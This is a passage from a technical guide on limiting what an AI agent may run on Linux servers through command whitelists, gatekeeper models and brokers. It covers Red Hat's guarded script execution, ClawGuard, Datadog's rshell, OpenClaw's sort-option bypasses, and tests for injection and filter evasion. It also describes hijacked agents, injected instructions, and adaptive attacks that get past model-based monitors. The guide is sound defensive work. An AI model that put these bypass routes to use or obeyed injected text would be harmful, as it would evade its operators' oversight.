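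### Red Hat's fixed tools

In the first release, Red Hat vetted every command in advance, and the model could only choose a tool and fill in a few values. Stacklok's catalog entry for the server, *redhat-linux*, lists 19 tools that cover hardware, memory, disks, network connections, processes, services, logs and files.

These tools were enough for common problems. In Red Hat's first demonstration, the model found that the main filesystem was nearly full and traced much of the space to two directories, one of which contained a single 25 GB file. It also read the configuration of a web server that wouldn't start and suggested a fix for a person to apply.

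Red Hat later published an example that the fixed tools couldn't solve. Users couldn't create files in the `/app1` directory. The system reported that it was out of space, but the disk-usage tool showed 9.7 GB free. The filesystem had run out of *inodes*, the records that hold information about each file and directory. Every new file needs one, so millions of tiny files can use them all up while half the disk is still empty.

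The disk-usage tool could not report inodes, and the model had no option to change that. Red Hat's *Server*, the reference page for the tools, lists the machine to inspect as the tool's only parameter.

### What guarded command execution added

Red Hat's solution was an optional, experimental feature called guarded command execution, which lets the model write a script for the server to run. Red Hat's *Guarded Command Execution* describes the steps:

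1. The model submits the script with a plain description and indicates whether it only reads.
2. A second model, the gatekeeper, checks that the script matches the description, only reads if the first model said so, and contains nothing malicious. It also applies a fixed policy, which allows software only from repositories already set up on the machine and forbids any other download.
3. If the script changes the system, a person has to approve it. A script that only reads can run without approval.
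4. The server runs the script, where possible in a sandbox that it creates with `systemd-run`, a command for starting programs under systemd's control.

In the `/app1` example, the model's first script ran `df -i`, which showed that all 12,583,104 inodes were in use. A second script counted the files in each top-level directory and found about 12.5 million in `/app1/source`. The user didn't want to delete them without consulting the application's owner, so he asked the model to raise the share of the disk that inodes may occupy. The model checked the command's manual page, found that the limit was 30% and proposed 35%. The user approved the change, and the model confirmed that inodes were available again.

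Nobody at Red Hat had to write a tool for any of these steps. The model could use whatever it knew about Linux, including commands that few administrators remember.

### What Red Hat gave up

With the fixed tools, the server runs only commands that Red Hat wrote. A hijacked model can misuse those commands to read things, but it can't supply its own program. With scripts, this guarantee depends on the gatekeeper's judgment. If the gatekeeper wrongly accepts a script as read-only, the script also skips human approval, so one error defeats two of the three safeguards.

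The reviewing models in the previous section let through between a tenth and half of the attacks. Red Hat names three models it has tested as gatekeepers, but its table has question marks instead of scores for them. The remaining safeguard is the sandbox, which Red Hat describes as "currently rudimentary". Red Hat also acknowledges that the feature increases the risk from prompt injection.

Whether a human must approve a request depends on how the user has set up the harness. In a Red Hat training lab, the harness approves every request automatically until the user switches modes, which Red Hat instructs users to do before trying guarded execution. An owner can require approval for every script, including read-only ones. Red Hat advises against this because people who have to approve many harmless requests may stop reading them.

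The server can also offer both the fixed tools and the scripts, but this is no safer than offering scripts alone. Red Hat warns that it may not improve results either, because the larger number of tools may confuse the agent.

An engineer who watches each step on a test machine may reasonably accept these terms. A broker that answers requests unattended would have no human check and would rely on the gatekeeper and the sandbox.

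### Whether one more operation would have been enough

Red Hat didn't need another operation to find the cause. `df` can print inode counts in the same table as free space, so a few extra columns in the existing tool would have shown the problem in the first reply. The `disk_free` operation in the sample policy has the same gap. Adding `itotal,iused,iavail` to its list of columns closes it without a new parameter or any additional authority.

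Finding the responsible directory takes a little more work, because Red Hat's directory tool sorts by size, name or date, but not by number of files. GNU's `du` can count inodes instead of bytes, so `dir_sizes` could take a second parameter with two permitted values, `bytes` and `inodes`. The count could be slow. If the server examined 100,000 files a second, 12.5 million would take 125 seconds, over the sample policy's limit of 40 seconds. A scheduled job could do the counting, as one already does for deleted files.

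Raising the inode limit changes the host, so a read-only broker would refuse it. The agent would recommend the command, and a person would run it themselves instead of clicking a button to approve it.

Two small additions would therefore have covered the whole diagnosis, but this is easy to see only in hindsight, and the next missing fact will probably be something else. For example, none of the 19 tools lists deleted files that are still open, so the agent in the full-disk example would have been stuck too. Such gaps are a good argument for scripts, especially on servers that run very different software. But an owner can find many of the gaps in advance by looking at what people have needed to know in the past.

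### Counting what real tasks need

An owner can build the list from evidence as follows:

1. *Record the requests of real tasks.* Engineers' command histories from past incidents are a good source. Another is an agent with an unrestricted shell on a disposable copy of the server that contains no real data. The broker's own log is less useful at first, because an agent rarely asks for an operation that it hasn't been told about.
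2. *Group the requests by the fact they seek.* `df -i` and `stat -f` can both show free inodes, so one operation can serve both.
3. *Rank the groups by frequency.* Repeats within a task should count once. Otherwise, a confused or hijacked agent that makes the same request 300 times could push it to the top.
4. *Work down the ranking.* For each group, the owner compares the requests it would cover with what the program behind it could reach, and adds an operation only if the benefit justifies the risk.

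Suppose an owner has logged 1,000 requests and ranked them. The figures in this example are invented:

| Operations on the list | Requests covered | Average gain from each operation added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 720 (72%) | 72 requests |
| 20 | 870 (87%) | 15 requests |
| 40 | 940 (94%) | 3.5 requests |

The last 20 operations double the amount of code to review and cover only 70 more requests, but leaving them out could stop many diagnoses, because a diagnosis usually takes several requests and a single refusal can end it. If each request independently has probability *p* of being on the list, a task that needs *n* requests has probability *p*ⁿ of getting them all. At 87% coverage, a task that needs 12 requests has a probability of 0.87¹², or about 19%.

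| Requests covered | Chance that a 3-request task gets everything | Chance that a 12-request task gets everything |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 37% | 2% |
| 87% | 66% | 19% |
| 94% | 83% | 48% |
| 99% | 97% | 89% |

By this calculation, the last 20 operations more than double the success rate of long tasks. But to reach 99%, the owner would have to cover 50 of the 60 remaining requests, which would take 50 more operations if each of those requests occurred only once.

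#### Why the calculation may be wrong

Requests within a task are probably related. An agent that asks about one disk will probably ask other questions about disks, so a whitelist that covers the first question is likely to cover the rest.

The way uncovered requests are spread across tasks can make a large difference. At 12 requests per task, the 1,000 requests come from about 83 tasks. With 40 operations on the list, 60 requests are not covered. If those 60 belong to 60 different tasks, only 23 tasks (28%) have all their requests covered. If they all come from five unusual tasks, the other 78 (94%) are fully covered. The calculated 48% lies between these extremes, and the coverage figure alone isn't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

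Clustering suggests the higher figure, but Red Hat's example suggests a lower one. Its model first made an ordinary request that the fixed tools could answer, then needed one unusual fact to find the cause.

The calculation also assumes that every refusal ends a task and that every permitted request helps. But after a refusal, an agent can sometimes work out the missing fact from other data. In Red Hat's example, the request for disk usage would count as covered even though the reply omitted the fact the agent needed. The log should therefore record whether each reply answered the question.

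A better test is to replay the logged tasks against the proposed list and count how many could finish. Suppose only four of the 1,000 requests were for deleted files that are still open, but each was the only request in its task that the list didn't cover. That operation might rank thirtieth by frequency, but it could be one of the first to add if operations are ranked by how many tasks they would allow to finish.

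Risk can also change the order. Agents may often ask to print a configuration file, but such files can contain passwords, so the owner might offer only a few named settings. The extra inode columns carry almost no risk, so they are worth adding even if an agent needs them only once a year.

### Responding to a missing command

When a task needs something that isn't on the list, the owner has several options besides allowing scripts.

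| Response | What it costs | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Add a typed operation | Code, review and tests. Every later task can use it. | Different tasks keep needing the same fact. |
| Add an option to an existing operation | A smaller change, but the operation becomes harder to check. | An operation already returns almost the right information. |
| Ask a person | A delay, and somebody's attention. | The need is rare, or the action would change something. |
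| Grant access for one task | Somebody has to review the grant, and the broker has to end it. | One job needs data that other jobs should not see. |
| Copy the data into the sandbox | The whole copy leaves the host and soon goes out of date. | The agent needs to analyze one set of data in many ways. |

Adding an option to an existing operation is often the easiest choice, as with the inode columns, but options accumulate. An operation that began with two parameters can end up with fifteen, some of which are safe only in certain combinations. By then, the operation is nearly as hard to review as the program it runs, and the owner should split it into smaller ones.

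Asking a person works only if that person understands the request. A hijacked agent can ask an engineer to run a command that the broker would refuse. An engineer who pastes it into an administrator's terminal gives the agent more authority than a careless whitelist entry would.

Copying data into the sandbox suits data that the agent could have read in full anyway, such as yesterday's web log. The agent can then analyze the copy freely, but any other program in the sandbox can also read it, as can anyone the sandbox can send data to.

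Copying works badly when the raw data is large and the answer is small. In the `/app1` example, a list of 12.5 million file names at 80 bytes each would be 1 GB. The sample broker would need 15,625 replies of 64 KB to send that list, but only one to send a count for each directory.

#### Rules for a single task

Access granted for one task can be broader than the permanent whitelist because it ends with the task. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts access rules for individual tasks in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own computer.

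Before an agent running under ClawGuard uses any tool, its model reads the user's task and proposes which commands, files and websites to permit or forbid. The agent hasn't read any web pages or files yet, so instructions injected into them can't influence the proposal. The user can edit the rules before accepting them. ClawGuard then adds baseline rules that no task can override, such as a ban on reading SSH keys.

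From then on, ClawGuard compares each tool call with the rules. It blocks a call if any part is forbidden, allows it if every part is permitted, and otherwise prompts the user. If the user doesn't answer in time, it blocks the call.

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models on six sets of attacks. They refused every request for approval to simulate the strictest use. When the attack was hidden in a skill file (reusable instructions that a user installs for an agent), the average share of attacks stopped rose from 57% to 87%. On two sets of attacks through MCP tools, it rose from 62% to 90% and from 76% to 94%.

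Instructions hidden in web pages and local files are the closest match to an injected line in a server log. The models stopped at least 93% of these on their own and at least 99% with ClawGuard.

The rules also blocked some legitimate work. When every request for approval was refused, the agents kept 87.4% of their original success rate on ordinary tasks. Allowing up to three approvals per task raised this to 95.1%. For operating-system tasks, which are the most relevant to a broker, the figure rose from 88.8% to 94.9%. Weaker models lost more, probably because they wrote less precise rules. Without approvals, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6% of its success rate, compared with 8.1% for GPT-5.4.

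A diagnosis may be harder to write rules for than these tasks, because nobody knows at the start where it will lead. The request "Find out why the web server has no space" doesn't mention the list of deleted files that the agent will need. In the tests, web tasks lost the most, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the variety of pages the agent had to visit. They did not measure how burdensome the approvals become over time.

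Some attacks also succeeded without any forbidden access. For instance, one skill file contained instructions for the agent to give certain websites a high score instead of reviewing them.

A read-only broker can use temporary grants without letting a model draft them. The owner prepares a few in advance, such as access to one application's logs, and keeps them disabled. When a task needs one, an administrator enables it for a single sandbox until the session ends, through a channel the agent can't reach. The administrator then only has to decide whether the task justifies the access, because the owner has already reviewed what the grant allows.

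### How a list grows

Datadog's restricted shell, rshell, shows that a whitelist can grow quickly even when its developers are careful. Datadog published an early version on 12 March 2026. It had 16 commands, mostly for reading and trimming text. By 22 May, Datadog had added the commands most needed for diagnosis, including `df`, `du`, `find` and `ps`. The table also includes the 25 June version and the shell documented for version 7.86 of Datadog's monitoring program, the Datadog Agent.

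| Version | Commands | Where a command can send its output |
|---|---|---|
| March | 16 | Only to the reply or another command |
| May | 33 | Also to `/dev/null`, which discards it |
| June | 35, including two that can shorten files | Also to files, if the optional remediation mode is on |
| Datadog Agent 7.86 | 42 | To the reply, another command or `/dev/null` |

The documentation for version 7.86 includes nine commands that the May version lacked. Seven report facts or compute checksums. Of these, `stat -f` shows free inodes, which would have revealed the cause in Red Hat's example, and `lsof` finds the deleted log in the full-disk example. The other two, `awk` and `jq`, run small programs that the agent writes. Even with the dangerous parts of `awk` removed, a reviewer has to check an interpreter rather than a command that only reports facts.

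More importantly, the June version added a *remediation mode* that, according to Datadog, lets commands write to directories that the owner has marked as writable. The mode is off by default, but the program that contains rshell can turn it on. The Datadog Agent presumably doesn't use it, since Datadog still describes the shell in version 7.86 as having no commands that write to the filesystem.

Even so, this weakens the earlier argument that a bad command list could not let an agent change files through rshell. The June version includes code for writing files, and a setting keeps it from running. An owner who builds rshell into another program should check that setting at every update.

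Each addition had a sensible purpose, but an owner who approved the March version and then installed every update without review would, within a few months, have allowed more than twice as many commands as they had approved. The customer's own list, which in Datadog's example permits only `cat` and `grep`, protects against this growth because a new command stays unavailable until someone at the customer adds it.

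### Signs that the list is the wrong width

A whitelist is probably too narrow if agents in many different tasks receive the same refusal. A burst of refusals within one session could instead come from an injected instruction, especially if it begins just after the agent has read a log. In that case, the owner should look for such an instruction before adding anything to the list.

Other signs that the whitelist is too narrow don't appear in the broker's log. Engineers may paste command output into the chat because the agent can't get it. They may also switch the broker off, or give the agent an ordinary login so that it can finish a job. A list that people bypass protects less than a somewhat longer one that they would use. A sudden drop in requests can look like a quiet week, but it's worth asking the team about because it may mean that people are bypassing the broker.

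A whitelist is probably too wide if it has entries that nobody uses. Each one still needs review whenever its program changes, and an attacker could still use it. Some entries may never have worked. For example, Red Hat's server has a tool for reading the security audit log, which requires administrator rights, but the setup instructions in Red Hat's *Using the MCP server for RHEL* create an ordinary account. Giving that account administrator rights to make the tool work would also give them to every other tool.

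Another sign that the whitelist is too broad is an entry that runs code the agent supplies, such as `awk`, Python or a general `run_script`. The owner can't list what such an entry returns, because the agent decides that with each request. If the log shows that agents use it mostly for the same three reports, the owner can replace it with three typed operations.

Low use alone isn't a reason to delete an entry. An operation such as `deleted_files` may go unused for six months and then provide the fact that explains a failure. The owner should record why each entry exists, so that a later reviewer can tell a forgotten experiment from an emergency tool.

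## Testing the whitelist and keeping it current

An entry can have a good reason to be on the list and still allow more than its owner intended. OpenClaw has a short list of text-processing commands that it runs without approval, and an owner can add `sort` to it. In early 2026, OpenClaw's developers had to repair the restrictions on that one command three times:

- Version 2026.2.19 fixed a check that missed one way of writing an option and so let `sort` write to a file, according to GitLab's *GHSA-3x3x-h76w-hp98* (2026).
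- Version 2026.2.22 dealt with a different option, which let `sort` start another program, as GitLab's *GHSA-vmqr-rc7x-3446* (2026) describes.
- Version 2026.2.23 fixed a check that abbreviated options could bypass. According to OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026), the check compared forbidden options by exact spelling and accepted some long options it didn't recognize.

A reviewer who had gone through the manual for `sort` and tried each option in every permitted spelling would probably have found all three.

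### An acceptance procedure

The reviewer needs a disposable copy of the server, with the same software versions and no real secrets. The five steps below work for a whole broker or a single new entry.

#### List every entry with its options

For each operation, the reviewer records the program's full path and version, every option the broker can pass, the source of each value and the account that runs the program. The reviewer should take these from the broker's code, because its documentation may be out of date. For `read_log` in the sample policy, the program is `/usr/bin/tail`, the only option is `--lines` with a whole number from 1 to 500, and the input is a file the broker has already opened. If the agent may pass any option, the reviewer can't complete the list and the entry fails at this step.

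#### Check the installed version's manual

For each option, the reviewer then asks the six questions from the section on deciding whether a command only reads. The manual has to match the program on the server. Older Ubuntu systems use GNU's `sort`, but Ubuntu's manual page for `sort` in a newer release describes a different program, from the uutils project. Most option names are the same, but `--buffer-size` has a different meaning. GNU's `sort` counts the buffer in units of 1,024 bytes, so a value of 1024 sets a starting buffer of 1 MB. The uutils page describes the value as a number of items to sort. If each line were 1 MB long, 1,024 lines would take up 1 GB, so a setting meant to save memory could use up the server's memory.

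Datadog's procedure for adding a command to rshell is a set of written instructions for a coding agent. According to the copy in Tessl's *implement-posix-command*, the agent looks up known ways to abuse the command, then sorts the options into "will implement", "maybe implement" and "do not implement". A person must approve the result before the agent writes any code. The instructions include a warning that skipping steps caused defects in every previous run.

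#### Confirm the refusals

The reviewer sends the broker requests it should refuse: unknown operations, extra fields, duplicate fields, values of the wrong type, numbers just outside the permitted range, and messages that stop halfway. If the agent can supply options, the reviewer also tries each forbidden option in abbreviated form, joined to its value, and after a file name. The reviewer has to confirm that nothing ran, even if the broker returns an error, because it might have started the program before reporting the error.

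GitHub's draft specification for its command parser requires at least 15 tests, two of which use malformed input. The developers must recheck the published test cases whenever the parser's behavior or the specification changes.

#### Trace the permitted commands

On Linux, `strace` records the system calls a program makes. The reviewer attaches it to the broker, has it follow every process the broker starts, and runs each permitted operation.

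| System calls | Expected | Needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Reading the requested data, shared libraries and language settings | Creating, renaming or deleting a file, or opening one for writing |
| Programs | The program named in the policy | A shell, a pager or any other program |
| Connections | The agent's socket, and systemd's for `service_status` | Any other socket or network address |

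The broker's own log file is an exception to the first row. A trace can also show that the broker checked one command and ran another. GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026) describes an earlier OpenClaw flaw of this kind. The check examined the arguments before a shell expanded them, so a command meant to process only its input could read local files. A trace would have shown the shell starting and the program opening those files.

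A trace covers only the code that ran, so a test with ten lines of input would miss the temporary files that `sort` writes for very large input. The reviewer should repeat each operation with empty input, very large input, a missing file and a file the account can't read.

#### Look for marker files

A marker is a random string that appears nowhere else on the server. The reviewer puts a different marker in each of several forbidden places, such as a home directory, `/etc` and the directory above the permitted logs. Others go behind a symbolic link in the log directory, in the broker's environment variables and in another process's arguments. The reviewer then runs every operation, repeats the requests that the broker should refuse, and searches all the replies, error messages and log entries for the markers. To check that the search can find a marker, the reviewer also puts one in a permitted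 log, where `read_log` should return it.

Marker files don't test every command, because Datadog exempts a few, such as `df`, from rshell's list of permitted directories. To test `df`, the reviewer can mount a small filesystem at a path whose name contains a marker. If the marker appears in the output, the owner has to decide whether the agent may see the names of all mounted filesystems.

### What a clean result shows

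Suppose a test program sends the broker 3,000 random requests and finds no failures. If each request had an independent probability *p* of failing, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998, or about 0.1%.

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The *rule of three* approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use in drug regulation.

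A failure rate of 0.1% is still high for a broker. The sample policy's limit of 30 requests a minute lets one caller make 43,200 requests a day, of which about 43 would fail. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.01% would take 30,000 trials without a failure. *STADS* (2018), a statistical framework for software testing, quotes a conjecture by Hamlet and Voas that reliability beyond 10⁸ executions without failure will probably never be testable.

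The calculation is also valid only if the test requests resemble those the broker will receive later. This may be roughly true for an honest agent if the tester bases the requests on real tasks, but an attacker will look for a request that triggers a flaw. If one possible request in a billion does so, 3,000 random requests have about a 1 in 330,000 chance of including it, while an attacker who finds the flaw by reading the broker's code needs only one request.

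Defenses against prompt injection can perform much worse when attacks are adapted to them. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard, tested with GPT-4o-mini, let through none of the fixed attacks but 28.0% of the adaptive ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it let through only 4.6% of the adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found attack success rates of up to 50.0% against defenses that had done well on fixed tests, although it used a small set of cases chosen because they were vulnerable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that success on fixed tests gives "only a false sense of security".

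These defenses had to recognize malicious text, which is harder than checking whether a number lies between 1 and 500. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that fixed code does better. In that study, an automated attacker adapted its attempts over hundreds of rounds, and every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Because the attacker chose its attempts based on earlier results, the rule of three can't be used to put the filter's failure rate below 0.02%.

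A broker therefore needs someone to try to break it, with access to the policy, the source code and the text of each refusal. In Datadog's instructions, this test comes after the ordinary ones pass and uses extreme numbers, endless input and misleading links. The next step is *fuzzing*, which runs a program on many generated inputs. Some of the starting inputs resemble those behind past vulnerabilities in GNU's version of the command. If the attacker finds nothing, the owner has learned that what one person tried in a few days didn't work, which is useful but can't be turned into a percentage.

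### Keeping the list current

These results apply to particular versions of the broker, its policy and the programs it runs. An operating system update can add an option to a program or replace the program, as with `sort` on Ubuntu. Fixed arguments reduce the risk because the agent can't use a new option, but an update can still change what an existing option does.

The owner should record the tested version of each program and have the broker compare it with the installed version at startup and after updates. Refusing every operation after any change would be safest, but it would give the owner a reason to put off security updates. A reasonable compromise is for the broker to suspend operations that pass the agent's text to a changed program and send a warning about the rest. Running the tests on a spare server before updating the real one is better still.

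OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced* describes a similar check of a program's identity. OpenClaw refuses to run a command if its name leads to a different file at launch than it did at approval. This detects a substitute placed earlier in `PATH`. For programs in protected locations, however, OpenClaw compares only the path, so an ordinary update to the same file would pass the check.

The broker also changes. rshell went from version 0.0.1 on 9 March 2026 to version 0.0.22 on 25 June, or about one version every five days. Nobody can repeat a full manual review that often, so the tests for refusals and markers need to run automatically.

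#### Entries added under pressure

During an outage, an engineer may add a broad entry because there is no time to write a narrow one. The entry tends to stay because leaving it in place breaks nothing. The broker can prevent this by requiring an expiry date for any entry that has not been through the full procedure, and refusing the operation after that date. Three days is enough for most incidents. Permanent entries need a review date instead, because automatic expiry could remove a rarely used one such as `deleted_files`.

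Automatic checks can catch some hasty additions. OpenClaw has an audit command that warns the owner if the list of safe commands includes an interpreter, such as Python, without specific rules for its arguments.

Somebody should also read the logged refusals every week, since they show where the list is too narrow. The owner can add any refused request that looks like an attack to the automatic tests, so that a later change to the broker can't start accepting it unnoticed.

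#### Switching off one command

When someone reports a flaw in one operation, the owner needs to disable that operation immediately without losing the others. Datadog can disable individual rshell commands from its backend, and it sets the permitted commands separately for each version of the Datadog Agent. If a new version fixes a bug in `find`, for instance, Datadog could keep `find` available there and withdraw it from servers running the old version. Every request passes through the backend, so a server that has lost its connection can't keep accepting requests under the old list.

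A broker that receives requests directly doesn't have that protection. If it fetches its list from a central server, it should stop using each copy after a set time, such as an hour. The owner of a single server can use a line in the policy file as the switch, with the broker reading it before each request. The owner should test either kind of switch regularly by disabling a harmless operation, confirming that the broker refuses it, and checking that any instance already running has stopped.

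#### Limiting what the broker's code can use

A developer can also add a capability to the broker by accident, for example by using a library function that writes a file. Whenever Datadog tests a change to rshell, it checks for this with an analyzer documented in pkg.go.dev's *analysis* (2026). The analyzer reads the Go source code and rejects any imported function, type or constant that isn't on a whitelist. It also bans some packages completely.

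One whitelist covers all the commands together, and each command also has a shorter one of its own. The code for `cat` therefore can't use a network function just because `ping` needs it. The analyzer also rejects whitelist entries that no code uses, so unused permissions don't accumulate. Datadog's tests check the analyzer by adding forbidden imports to a temporary copy of the code and confirming that the analyzer reports them.

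gVisor, a sandbox for containers, has a narrower check of the same kind. According to gVisor's *checkunsafe* (2025), it allows code that bypasses Go's memory protections only in files with particular names. The sample broker could use this approach to confine the code that starts programs to one short file, which a reviewer would read after every change. An import check can't tell whether the code is correct, however. A function that may open files for reading can still open the wrong one.

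### Reviewing "please allow sort"

Suppose the owner has extended `dir_sizes` to a directory of customer uploads with 20,000 subdirectories. At 50 bytes per entry, the full list is 1 MB, but a reply holds only 64 KB, or about 1,280 entries. The agent can't tell which customer is using the most space, because the largest directories may be missing from the reply. An engineer opens a pull request titled "please allow sort", which adds an operation that passes the output of `du` to `sort` with any options the agent chooses except `--output`.

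The reviewer can't list the permitted options, so the entry already fails as written. The engineer explains that the agent only needs the largest directories listed first. That takes three fixed options, `--numeric-sort`, `--reverse` and `--zero-terminated`, and no file names. The reviewer continues with both forms.

*Manual.* The server has GNU's version of `sort`. The table shows the options that matter.

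| Option | What it does | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| `--output` | Writes the result to a file | Refuse |
| `--compress-program` | Runs another program on temporary files | Refuse |
| `--temporary-directory` | Chooses where temporary files go, as the variable `TMPDIR` also does | Refuse, and leave `TMPDIR` unset |
| `--files0-from` | Reads the names of its input files from another file | Refuse, because a check on the request would not see those names |
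| `--random-source` | Opens a file to get random data | Refuse |
| `--buffer-size`, `--parallel` | Set the memory and the number of threads | Fix the values |
| The three requested options | Set the order and the separator | Accept |

The engineer's version blocks only the first row. OpenClaw now denies the first five rows, leaves `sort` off its default list, and rejects options it doesn't recognize.

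The engineer's version fails the refusal test because it checks only for the exact spelling of `--output` and so accepts the abbreviated form. The fixed version has no parameter for options, and the broker refuses any request that includes an option.

In a trace with 20,000 entries, the fixed version starts `du` and `sort` and writes no files. With several gigabytes of input, `sort` creates temporary files, so this version would also need an input limit.

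The fixed version returns no markers from outside the uploads directory. It does return customer names, because the subdirectories are named after customers, but `dir_sizes` already returned them with the owner's approval.

The reviewer declines the pull request. The fixed version could pass with an input limit, but the broker can sort 20,000 entries with a few lines of its own code, which avoids adding another program whose versions must be tracked. The engineer instead changes `dir_sizes` to return the largest directories first.

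This change needs a test too, because the broker used to stop reading at 64 KB and now has to read the whole list before choosing what to return. The reviewer sets a limit of 4 MB and asks for an error if the list is longer, since ranking only half the directories would mislead the agent. Until the change is ready, the engineer can run the two commands by hand and give the agent the answer.

### Checklist

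Before testing:

- Write down the reason for the entry and the fact the agent needs.
- List the program's path and version, every permitted option, the source of each value and the account.
- Check each option against the manual for the installed version.
- Consider whether the agent's sandbox or the broker's own code could do the job instead.

On a disposable copy of the server:

- Send unknown, malformed and oversized requests, and confirm that the broker refuses them and starts nothing.
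- Try forbidden options in every spelling the program accepts.
- Trace each operation with ordinary, empty, very large and unreadable input.
- Explain every write, program launch and connection in the trace.
- Search all output for markers from forbidden places, and confirm that the permitted marker appears.
- Have somebody try to break the entry, with access to the code and the policy.

After approval:

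- Record the tested versions, the reviewer's name and the next review date.
- Put an expiry date on any entry that skipped a step.
- Repeat the tests when the broker, the policy or a listed program changes.
- Check automatically what the broker's code imports.
- Read the refusals every week and turn suspicious ones into tests.
- Test the switch that disables a single operation.
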